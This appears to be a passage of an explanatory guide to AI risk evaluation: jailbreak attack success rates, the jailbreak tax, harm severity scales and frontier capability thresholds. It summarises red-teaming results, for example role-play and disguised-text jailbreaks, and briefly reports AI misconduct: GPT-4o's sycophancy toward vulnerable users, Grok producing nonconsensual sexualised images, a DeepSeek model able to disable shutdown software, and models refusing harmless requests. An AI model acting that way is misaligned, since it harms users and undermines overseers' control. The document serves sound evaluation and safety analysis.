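The interval also accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the 100 prompts are like a random sample of the requests that matter, but in practice someone wrote them. It doesn't account for bias in the judge, and it covers only first attempts.

### Correct, useful and new

If Model M's maker fixed all of this, with well-chosen prompts, many attempts and a judge who always correctly decided whether an answer broke the rules, the ASR would accurately measure how often an attacker can get a forbidden answer. It still wouldn't measure how useful that answer would be to the attacker.

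An answer counted as a successful attack might be wrong, too general to act on, or no better than an encyclopaedia entry. It takes an expert to check whether an answer about weapons is correct, and checking whether it is useful also requires knowing something about who is asking and where they are stuck. Controlled uplift studies test whether it adds anything new.

Many judges don't make even the first of these checks. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) criticises existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether the model produced harmful content at all. Two of its finer categories cover responses where the model fails to notice the malicious intent but gives the attacker little or no help. In one, the output is unrelated to the request, and in the other, it consists of fragments or superficial remarks. A judge that only looks for refusals would count both as successful attacks.

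### DeepSeek R1's 100%

The best-known ASR of recent years came from Cisco, a networking and security company, in January 2025. Its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, tested R1, a new reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They picked 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests about cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities and similar subjects. An automated program looked for a jailbreak for each prompt and found one for all 50, an ASR of 100%, for less than $50 in total. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's o1 had an ASR of 26% in the same test, and the other models fell between 36% and 96%.

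Most of the four elements of an ASR are fairly clear here. The goals were a random sample from HarmBench, and the attacker had an automated tool. Cisco defined its ASR as the percentage of requests for which the tool found a jailbreak, so one working attack per request was enough, although Cisco's post doesn't give the number of attempts. The success criteria are looser. Cisco explains the 100% by saying that every prompt got an "affirmative answer", and the team detected refusals automatically and had people verify the jailbreaks.

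With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 93% to 100% for R1 and about 16% to 40% for o1. So the difference between the two models is real, at least for this attack, and the result is good evidence that R1's refusals were weak. But Cisco didn't report whether R1's answers were correct, and most of the subjects it lists have little to do with mass casualties.

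Later tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show that a model can comply with far more malicious requests than others and still be less capable. In September 2025, CAISI published results for three DeepSeek models, including R1, and four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Yet the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test of ability. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

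DeepSeek's models would rank as the most dangerous of these by compliance, but an American model would rank first by ability. Neither ranking is adequate alone, because an attacker needs a model that is able to help and that either complies or can be made to comply. CAISI's announcement also had a political purpose, and the commerce secretary used it to declare that American AI "dominates", but the benchmark results are specific enough to support this point.

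Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with its V4 Pro, released in 2026, shows the same problem over time. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that V4 Pro blocked every direct high-risk request but that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. R1's ASR in Cisco's test was about the same, although DeepSeek's models had become much more capable by the time of V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests used different prompts and attacks, so the two ASRs aren't strictly comparable. But an ASR that is already close to 100% can barely rise, however much more an attacker could get out of the newer model.

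The gap between the models also varies widely by subject, which the average of eight months doesn't show. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a set of hard cybersecurity challenges, they scored 32% and 71%. Someone worried about cyberattacks would therefore draw a different conclusion from someone worried about scientific knowledge, and the near-perfect attack success rate doesn't help in choosing between those conclusions.

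R1's result is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2026, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI safety group had found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. The group also found that the model could disable software meant to shut it down. Counting answers to harmful prompts would not have revealed this failure.

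### Success rates on weapons prompts

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) left out insults and scams and tested ten commercial models only on prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers, from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, wrote 200 prompts and took 180 more from an existing benchmark. They sent each prompt in three forms: as a plain request, in disguised text, and inside a role-play. Two raters classified every response as safe or unsafe.

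On the team's own prompts, the median ASR across the ten models was 33.8% for plain requests, 51.5% for disguised ones and 86.0% for the role-play. Models differed just as much. Depending on the attack, the ASR was between 2% and 28% for Claude Opus 4 and between 89% and 96% for Mistral Small.

These findings about refusals show that a test using only plain requests, like Model M's, can badly understate what a slightly cleverer attacker would get. They also show that some companies had done far better than others at teaching their models to refuse. The two raters agreed well (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the classification was at least consistent.

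Two people can agree that an answer looks unsafe without knowing whether it would work. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were correct or gave anyone uplift. They describe the models as having comparable capabilities, but they measured only how the models responded to the prompts. If Mistral Small answered 96% of the questions badly and Claude Opus 4 answered 2% of them brilliantly, Claude Opus 4 could be the greater danger. The study gives no evidence that this happened, but its ASRs can't rule it out.

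Comparisons between types of weapon need the same caution. The median ASR was 71.3% for chemical prompts, 65.7% for biological, 58.2% for radiological and 55.1% for nuclear, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons information was the most accessible. That may be right, but the chemical prompts may also have been closer to ordinary chemistry, which models rightly discuss. The role-play also doubled the ASR on the benchmark's harmless prompts, which contained no weapons request, so some of its effect may come from how the raters reacted to the fictional framing.

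Kumar and colleagues imagined a determined attacker with technical skill but no expertise, similar to the novice in the catastrophic threat model. Their test sampled only one response to each version of a prompt, at the least random setting, so it simulated a far less persistent attacker than the one they imagined.

Reporting willingness, detail and ability separately is more informative. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) does this for another Chinese company's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. For cyber risks, CAISI sent the model 30 clearly malicious requests and measured how often it complied. CAISI then used a list of keywords for each question to count the relevant details in each response. Separately, it tested how well the model could carry out hacking tasks.

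GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that required building working attacks on software, without stating any malicious purpose. A low attack success rate on the first test would have been a very misleading guide to the model's behavior on the second. CAISI also points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals entirely, so CAISI's results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

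CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI says the benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed but wrong answer would score highly.

### Do jailbroken answers lose quality?

One argument for treating a high ASR as less alarming than it looks is that jailbreaks often work by confusing the model, which may also make its answers worse. An attacker who got past the refusals would then be using a much less able assistant.

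In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this without grading bomb instructions. They taught versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to make the models answer. The questions had known answers, so the team could check whether a jailbroken model got them right. They also reworded arithmetic problems to be about weapons or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own training led it to refuse them.

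They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right but only 60% after a jailbreak, the relative drop in accuracy, called the jailbreak tax, is 25%. Nikolić and colleagues measured accuracy only on the questions that the model answered, so refusals didn't count as mistakes. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the jailbreak. There was no clear relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how accurate the answers were. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by as much as 26%. A jailbreak with an ASR near 100% therefore may or may not make the model's answers much less accurate.

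Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that jailbreaking reduced the larger models' performance by about as much as the small ones'. Newer evidence has superseded that result. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), using five sets of biology questions. They tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

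This seems to be mainly because many of the jailbreaks disguise the question, and weaker models can't decipher it. A stronger model understands it and answers almost as well as usual. Under the most effective jailbreak, which could also get past the filters Anthropic was using, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%. Averaged over all 28 jailbreaks, it still scored higher on every set of questions than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without any jailbreak. That comparison matters more to an attacker than the tax does, because it shows how good the remaining help is.

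Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer task, where the model worked as an agent, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Two months later, CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the loss on the kind of extended work that a weapons project would involve.

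Zhu and colleagues advise that an argument for a frontier model's safety should not assume that jailbreaking makes its answers worse, unless someone has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. They expect future models to retain even more of their ability when jailbroken. They studied only models from Anthropic, where they work, and used harmless questions as a substitute for dangerous ones. Most of their jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters. Still, the advice is more credible because it comes from a developer's own researchers, who rarely give up a reassuring argument.

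Model M's testers sent plain requests, so no jailbreak lowered the quality of the six weapons answers. If Model M is a strong model, an attacker who found a good jailbreak for the other 94 requests might also get answers nearly as good as those the model gives a legitimate researcher.

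## How to read a harm severity scale

An attack success rate gives an insult the same weight as working advice on a weapon. Many product testers therefore also score each harmful answer on a severity scale, an ordered set of levels for how bad an output, flaw or outcome is. Model M's maker might then report that the 20 successful attacks produced mostly mild harm. The meaning of "mild" depends on what the scale measures. Some scales rank text by how offensive it is, some rank flaws by what a hacker could steal, and the legal definitions of catastrophe are based on casualties and dollars.

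### How bad it is to show the text

Microsoft sells a filter, Azure AI Content Safety, that scores text from 0 to 7 in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's customer guide, *Harm categories*, says the level indicates the severity of the consequences "of showing the flagged content". So the scale mainly measures what happens when somebody sees the text, which is what the operator of a forum or chatbot needs to know. It isn't designed to measure what a reader could do with the text afterwards.

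In the hate category, "I hate you" is a 2. Calling everyone in an identity group ugly is a 4, because it attacks people for who they are. In the violence category, a remark that some people need a slap is a 3, instructions for killing a stranger are a 5, a declaration that "we must kill them all" is a 6, and a threat to blow up a hospital is a 7. The level rises with hostility, gore and support for violence, so the declaration ranks above the instructions even though it contains no practical information.

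The same number doesn't mean the same thing in all four categories. Detailed instructions for suicide are a 6, while instructions for killing somebody else are a 5. One line about two people enjoying sex is also a 5, though presumably nobody at Microsoft thinks it is as bad as advice on murder. The categories are separate so that each customer can set its own limit for each one. The maker of a children's game will want a much lower limit for sexual content than the maker of a writing tool for novelists.

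Microsoft condenses the scale to safe, low, medium and high for customers who run models on its Foundry platform. The "medium" level for violence includes instructions for a violent act that can result in "individual or mass harm". Text about hurting one person can therefore get the same level as text about hurting thousands. Text that mentions violence in a scientific or educational context can count as safe.

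The filter's settings can also confuse people. A "high" threshold flags only the worst content, which makes it the most permissive setting apart from off, yet the guide calls it the most restrictive. A risk officer who reads that a product passed its tests "with filters on high" should ask what the filters blocked.

### What an attacker could steal

Security engineers use severity ratings to decide what to repair first. Microsoft rates a flaw in an AI system "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the victim clicking on anything. If the victim has to click, the rating drops to "important". If a flaw lets an attacker copy a model by querying it, the rating depends on how confidential the model is, from "low" for a public model to "critical" for a highly confidential one.

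Microsoft's guide to these ratings also lists harmful content, but gives it no severity rating. Staff decide only whether a report is in scope for investigation. Content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons belongs on the list if it contains information that isn't readily available to the public. This test sensibly compares the content with a baseline, which the Azure scale doesn't do. But the result is only a yes or a no, so an answer that would help somebody build a weapon can never be rated "critical" under this scheme. A product report of "no critical flaws" may therefore be accurate without providing any information about weapons.

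### How closely to supervise a project

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes two scales that the chipmaker NVIDIA uses for its own AI models. The first rates a model from MR1 to MR5 on what it is for, what it can do and how independently it acts, and the highest of the three scores becomes the model's level. Among uses, retail is MR1, healthcare and transport are MR3, and defence is MR4. Among abilities, machine translation is MR1 and "a wide variety of undefined capabilities" is MR5. An agent that acts without anyone's approval is also MR5.

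The level determines who has to approve the work. For an MR1 model, engineers only document their test results. An MR5 model needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. A product can rise from MR3 to MR4 if a team moves it from transport to defence, even if the model stays the same. A team can also lower an MR5 model to MR4 by testing it for a well-defined use and technically restricting it to that use.

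Frontier models start at MR5 because nobody can list in advance everything they might do. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the level reflects uncertainty about a model rather than a test result. A frontier model that was useless to a would-be poisoner and one that was very helpful would both start at MR5.

NVIDIA's second scale scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

score = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

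Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for hazards that last longer, start faster or are harder to notice and predict. The first bracket is the severity, which has no term for the number of victims. A fault that instantly and permanently injures one person gets the maximum severity of 4. An epidemic that spreads gradually and does permanent harm gets 2.5 (2 for duration and 0.5 for onset), even if it kills a million people.

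Simkin and colleagues give exact scores little weight and rely more on comparisons between hazards. Their sample entry scores disinformation at 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards, but the formula can't produce 49, so the entry is best read as a template. They say that NVIDIA would stress-test frontier models against extreme scenarios, because its usual list of hazards suits products with known uses. The formula probably works well enough for comparing faults in a warehouse robot, but it can't identify a mass-casualty risk.

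### Deaths and dollars

Legislators have defined catastrophe by the size of the outcome. California's SB 53 covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

The model must also have done one of three things:

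- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information a model outputs doesn't count if people can get it in substantially the same form from a source other than an AI model. Like Microsoft's rule about weapons content, this exclusion builds a baseline into the definition.

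The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same figures and the same three kinds of conduct. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York changed the threshold to bring the law closer to California's, which is easier for companies, and not because of any finding that catastrophes begin at 51 casualties rather than 100. An Amazon study of novices, for instance, uses a floor of 100 casualties.

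OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar, counting harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic cost reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the gravest risks would get enough attention, and says its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. But OpenAI's May 2026 document explaining its compliance with the new laws covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

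An attack that killed 200 people would therefore be above the line in one OpenAI document and below it in the other. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the higher line may also change.

### Why a 6 doesn't convert into anything

Here is what each scheme puts in order:

| Scheme | What gets the rating | What raises the rating | Does the number of victims count? |
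|---|---|---|---|
| Azure content levels, 0 to 7 | A text | Hostility, explicitness, support for harm | No |
| Microsoft's flaw ratings, low to critical | A security flaw | What an attacker gains, and how easily | No |
| NVIDIA's model levels, MR1 to MR5 | A model and its intended use | Sensitive uses, broad abilities, independence | No |
| NVIDIA's hazard score, 1 to 64 | A hazard | Frequency, duration, sudden onset, difficulty of noticing or predicting it | No |
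| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | A possible incident | No levels; one line at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | A possible outcome | No levels; one line at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes |

Levels on a harm severity scale such as Azure's can't be converted into levels of catastrophic risk, because the two scales can rank the same texts in opposite orders. For example, the Azure scale puts a slogan calling for the murder of an ethnic group well above a dry paragraph that solves a technical problem for somebody building a weapon. The paragraph would rank above the slogan on a scale of how much each could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

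Even a table that reversed the order would fail, because two dry paragraphs might both score 2 when only one of them would help a novice. The score doesn't show which one, so a reader has to get that from the threat model.

The word "critical" can mean different things on different severity scales. For a Microsoft security engineer, a critical flaw might be one that lets a stranger read a customer's email, and a good patch would fix it. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity describes what a model can do to other people's systems. According to OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, the Astra model reached this threshold. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra could have this rating even if it had no critical flaws in Microsoft's sense.

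"High" also means different things on different scales. On the Foundry scale it can describe a piece of extremist propaganda, while in OpenAI's framework it describes a model that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. Microsoft also uses "critical" and "high" for capability levels in its own frontier framework, so the company can mean three different things by these words, depending on which team wrote the report.

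### Harms that people dispute

Another problem with severity scores is that people disagree about what counts as harm. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides risks into two types. People may dispute the definition and threat level of a dissentive risk, such as hate speech. They agree on the definition and danger of a consentive risk, such as leaked private data or material for phishing attacks, so a properly working model should not produce such content in any context. The paper acknowledges that real risks lie on a spectrum between the two.

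Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers this way and found that 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive risks, 14 with both, and two with neither. They think this is the wrong balance, since researchers spend much of their effort suppressing answers that may be acceptable in some settings. One result is models that refuse harmless requests.

The distinction changes what a score means. If two raters disagree about a model leaking a customer's medical record, the disagreement is probably a mistake that a clearer instruction will fix. But when raters disagree about a crude joke about a religion, their disagreement may be the most informative part of the result. If five raters give the joke a 0 and five give it a 4, the average is 2, a level that nobody chose. A tester would do better to publish the split, along with who the raters were and what definition they used.

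Feffer and colleagues put answers to "how to build a bomb?" among the dissentive risks. They point out that similar information is on Wikipedia, and that testers often use the question just to show that safeguards are brittle. They even put a request for a plan to destroy humanity in this group. This fairly describes how researchers use such prompts, but it groups together two kinds of disagreement. People argue about the joke because they have different values, and no experiment will settle that. Nearly everyone who argues about a weapons answer agrees that mass murder is terrible, but they disagree about whether the answer would help anyone commit it, which specialists and uplift studies can investigate.

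The consentive group also has exceptions that depend on context. For example, companies write fake phishing emails to train their own staff. Agreement about a harm also doesn't make it severe. Everyone may agree that a model shouldn't reveal a stranger's phone number, even though the stranger may suffer nothing worse than a few unwanted calls.

### Model M's weapons answers score 2

Suppose Model M's maker runs the 20 successful answers through a classifier that uses the Azure scale. (All the scores here are invented.) The six weapons answers each score 2, and the other 14, which include an insult to an ethnic group, each score 4.

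Level 2 in Microsoft's guide covers violence-related text that isn't very graphic and doesn't endorse any bad intention. That fits these six answers quite well, because they are calm and technical and don't mention a victim or a wish to hurt anybody. Level 5 includes direct instructions for harming people, but only when they explain how to harm specific individuals or groups. A chemist who recognised what a procedure was for might still insist on a 5, but even a 5 would rank the answer below a slogan.

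The average severity of the 20 answers is 3.4. If the next version of Model M gave six more weapons answers of the same kind and nothing else changed, the average would fall to about 3.1. The report would then show milder failures even though the model gave twice as many weapons answers. Averaging is doubtful in any case, because nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

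Filtering answers by severity score makes the attack success rate a worse guide to weapons risk. If the maker blocks everything that scores 4 or more, the 14 other answers disappear and the rate drops from 2% to 0.6%, but all six weapons answers still get through. The maker has improved its product for ordinary customers, but a novice looking for a weapon can get the same help as before.

The Azure scale does what its designers intended. An insult is worse than a page of chemistry for most people who might see it on a screen. A risk officer should set aside the six answers' severity scores and ask what the answers would let somebody do.

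### Grave harm below the catastrophic line

Relying only on the definitions of catastrophe causes the opposite mistake. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered people, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. In a May 2 post, it said that its offline tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

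A content scale would probably have missed it as well. Users at the time shared a reply in which ChatGPT told someone who had stopped taking their medication that it was proud of them. The reply contains no hate, sex or violence, so a classifier could easily score it 0.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. In November, seven more lawsuits followed in California, four of them over suicides. OpenAI disputed the Raines' claims and said ChatGPT had urged their son to seek help more than 100 times. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so it can't have caused his death. The lawsuits are about GPT-4o's behaviour more generally, and they contain allegations, not findings.

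Even if every allegation were true, these deaths would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, because the law counts casualties within a single incident and each suicide is a separate death. A lawyer might argue that one faulty model is one incident, however many people it harms, but talking somebody into suicide doesn't obviously fit any of the three kinds of conduct either. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophe instead of more immediate risks such as bias and misinformation. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework wouldn't have covered the problem either, because the company had moved manipulation out of it ten days before the sycophantic update. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would deal with those risks through its terms of service and by monitoring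 how people used its models.

The case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, involved far more victims and no known deaths. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Most of the targets were women who had not consented. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature in January 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

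Three million images do not add up to 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, and humiliation isn't property damage. So the episode doesn't register on the catastrophic definitions at all. It might not have looked very serious on a content scale either. Microsoft's "low" level for sexual images includes a "racy display", which is probably where a picture of a woman in a bikini would go. The rating would be the same whether she had posed for the picture or a stranger had made it from her graduation photo. The harm was in the lack of consent, and a classifier can't see that in the image. (Sexual images of children are another matter, and are illegal in many countries whatever level a filter assigns.)

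In both cases, the tester needed to know something about the person affected. For Model M's weapons answers, the tester also needed to know what the reader could do next, but that information was missing.

### A loss of $90 billion that doesn't count

Google had a very different failure in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War and sometimes refused to draw white people when users asked. On February 22, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The following Monday, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 4%, reducing its market value by about $90 billion.

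The pictures offended many people, but the main loss was to Google's reputation. Product harm testing rightly includes such losses, and a company's own severity scale may well put this episode near the top. If the fall in Google's share price counted as damage, the total would also be 90 times California's $1 billion threshold, but both state laws exclude any loss in the value of equity. This matters when reading a company's internal ratings, because "severe" in a product report may mean severe for the company.

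### Ranking by the worst outcome or by present harm

OpenAI's reason for its high bar is essentially an argument for ranking risks by their worst outcome. Frequent problems get attention because customers complain and journalists write about them, but an epidemic that hasn't happened draws no complaints. Testing can make this imbalance worse. Feffer and colleagues found that red teamers under time pressure kept returning to areas where harmful outputs were easy to get, which could leave the harder areas untested. A programme that ranks risks by the number of failures found will therefore tend to put the most easily found risks at the top.

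Severity also depends on whether the harm can be undone. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if its harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. Unlike a sycophantic model, which the company could begin withdrawing after three days, a pathogen can't be withdrawn once it is released.

On the other hand, GPT-4o and Grok have already harmed people, whereas catastrophe estimates depend on long chains of steps that nobody has seen completed. A tester who predicts that an update will harm users can find out within weeks whether the prediction was right. A product harm that ends in death is also as irreversible as any catastrophe. And these products have so many users that even a low rate of harm affects many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.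 With over 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people a week. The figure shows how many vulnerable people a change in the model's manner can reach, though it doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their distress.

The ranking of everyday and catastrophic harms by expected deaths depends on the probability of catastrophe, which evaluators would struggle to estimate within a factor of 100. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a billion users contributes to one death a year for every ten million of them, or 100 deaths a year. Suppose it also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The attack then accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year and is the bigger problem. If the added chance is 1 in 100,000, the attack accounts for 10 expected deaths a year, and the everyday deaths are the bigger problem.

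A company that can't estimate this probability shouldn't claim to have a single ranking. It can use the worst outcome to decide whether a dangerous capability needs stronger safeguards before release, and the frequency and gravity of present harm to decide whether the product is fit to sell. A good result on one shouldn't excuse a bad result on the other. The two kinds of work also compete for money and staff less often than the argument implies. For example, testing for sycophancy in April 2025 would have cost OpenAI very little and wouldn't have taken any biologists away from studying weapons.

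## How to read a capability threshold

A developer that chooses safeguards by the worst possible outcome needs a way to tell when a model could contribute to it. Most frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds for this. The company says in advance what it will do if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas Model M's maker can publish an attack success rate of 2% and an average severity of 3.4 without promising to do anything.

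### The five parts of a threshold

Amazon's threshold for weapons is only a sentence long, so it is a convenient one to take apart. Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a model crosses the line if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a person who isn't an expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". The instruction must also provide "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. That gives five parts:

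- Actor: somebody without expertise in the subject.
- Task: producing a weapon and deploying it.
- Degree of help: enough uplift for the person to succeed reliably.
- Baseline: public research and existing tools, such as internet search.
- Consequence: Amazon won't release the model to the public until it has put suitable safeguards in place.

The actor, task and baseline come from the threat model. Adding the degree of help and the consequence turns the threat model into a decision rule.

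A small change in any part of a threshold can change the verdict. If a model would let a science graduate make a weapon but not help deploy it, the model would cross OpenAI's weapons threshold, which covers the creation of a known biological or chemical threat. It might stay below Amazon's, which covers deployment too. If a model raises the graduate's chance of success from 1% to 20%, most people would call the increase material, but the graduate would hardly be succeeding "reliably", because four out of five attempts would still fail.

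### Six companies' thresholds

The table below takes its wording from Microsoft's framework of February 2026, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Amazon's framework, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI still described its framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Where a company has several levels, the table shows the main one at which it holds back a release. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI call this level "high", and Google calls it a critical capability level.

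Anthropic's entry is older and shows the wording of its May 2025 policy, which had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The company has since replaced that policy.

| Company and risk | Actor | Task | Degree of help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, weapons | A person with a general science or technical education, or an expert with a PhD | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat, or a novel one in the expert's case | "Meaningful uplift" | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models |
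| Amazon, weapons | A person without expertise in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | "Material uplift" | Other public research and tools |
| Google, weapons | People with low to medium resources | CBRN attack scenarios that Google has defined | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Meta, weapons | Low-, moderate- or high-skilled groups, depending on the weapon | Chemical or biological attack scenarios that Meta has defined | Could "substantially contribute" | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
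| OpenAI, weapons | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, weapons (May 2025) | A person with a basic background in science or engineering | Make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it | Significant help | Online resources of 2023 |
| Microsoft, cyber | A person of low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | "Meaningful uplift" | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models |
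| Amazon, cyber | A person with, for example, an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | Find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | "Material uplift" | Other public research and tools |
| Google, cyber | Not specified | High-impact attacks | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Meta, cyber | Not specified | Large-scale break-ins, automated use of critical flaws, or mass scams | Could "substantially contribute" | What is feasible without frontier AI |
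| OpenAI, cyber | Not specified | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of flaws | Removes existing bottlenecks | Not specified |

When a model reaches one of these levels, each company holds back its release until it considers its safeguards good enough. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have a higher level, "critical", at which they may have to stop developing the model as well.

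The baselines differ much more. In a hypothetical test, 10% of novices finish a practice task with textbooks and a search engine, 25% with the best free open-weight model, and 30% with a developer's new model. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, so it would find a gain of 20 percentage points. Microsoft would find a gain of only five, because it counts open-weight models among the tools people already have. Microsoft's method better measures what this one release adds, but Google's is a better guide to how dangerous the ability is.

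Google does consider other companies' models later, however, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers whether similar public models have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. At either company, a competitor's weaker safeguards can make a release easier to justify.

Google also classifies weapons attackers by their resources, while most of the others use education or skill. A biologist with a doctorate and a small budget fits Google's description but not Amazon's. In its April 2026 version, Google added a lower threshold, the "tracked capability level", for models that could help such people carry out CBRN attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

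Several of the cyber thresholds don't specify an attacker, probably because the model may carry out most of the attack itself. Meta's unusually broad list of tasks includes scams if automation makes them big enough to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Microsoft's red team tested its automated scammer as a responsible AI harm, so two companies could test much the same ability under different programmes.

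### From benchmark to release at Microsoft

Microsoft has published its process in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The company first screens models on benchmarks of general ability. This screening covers any model that counts as a frontier model under the EU, California or New York rules, and any model that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

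Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every strong model passes is no use for comparing them. The weakness of this stage is that it infers dangerous abilities from scores for reasoning and coding. Microsoft considers these scores the most useful early warning currently available, and intends to screen for the dangerous abilities more directly as tests improve. The rule about computing power is also crude, because a short round of training on specialised data could improve one narrow skill with a fraction of the computing power the rule specifies.

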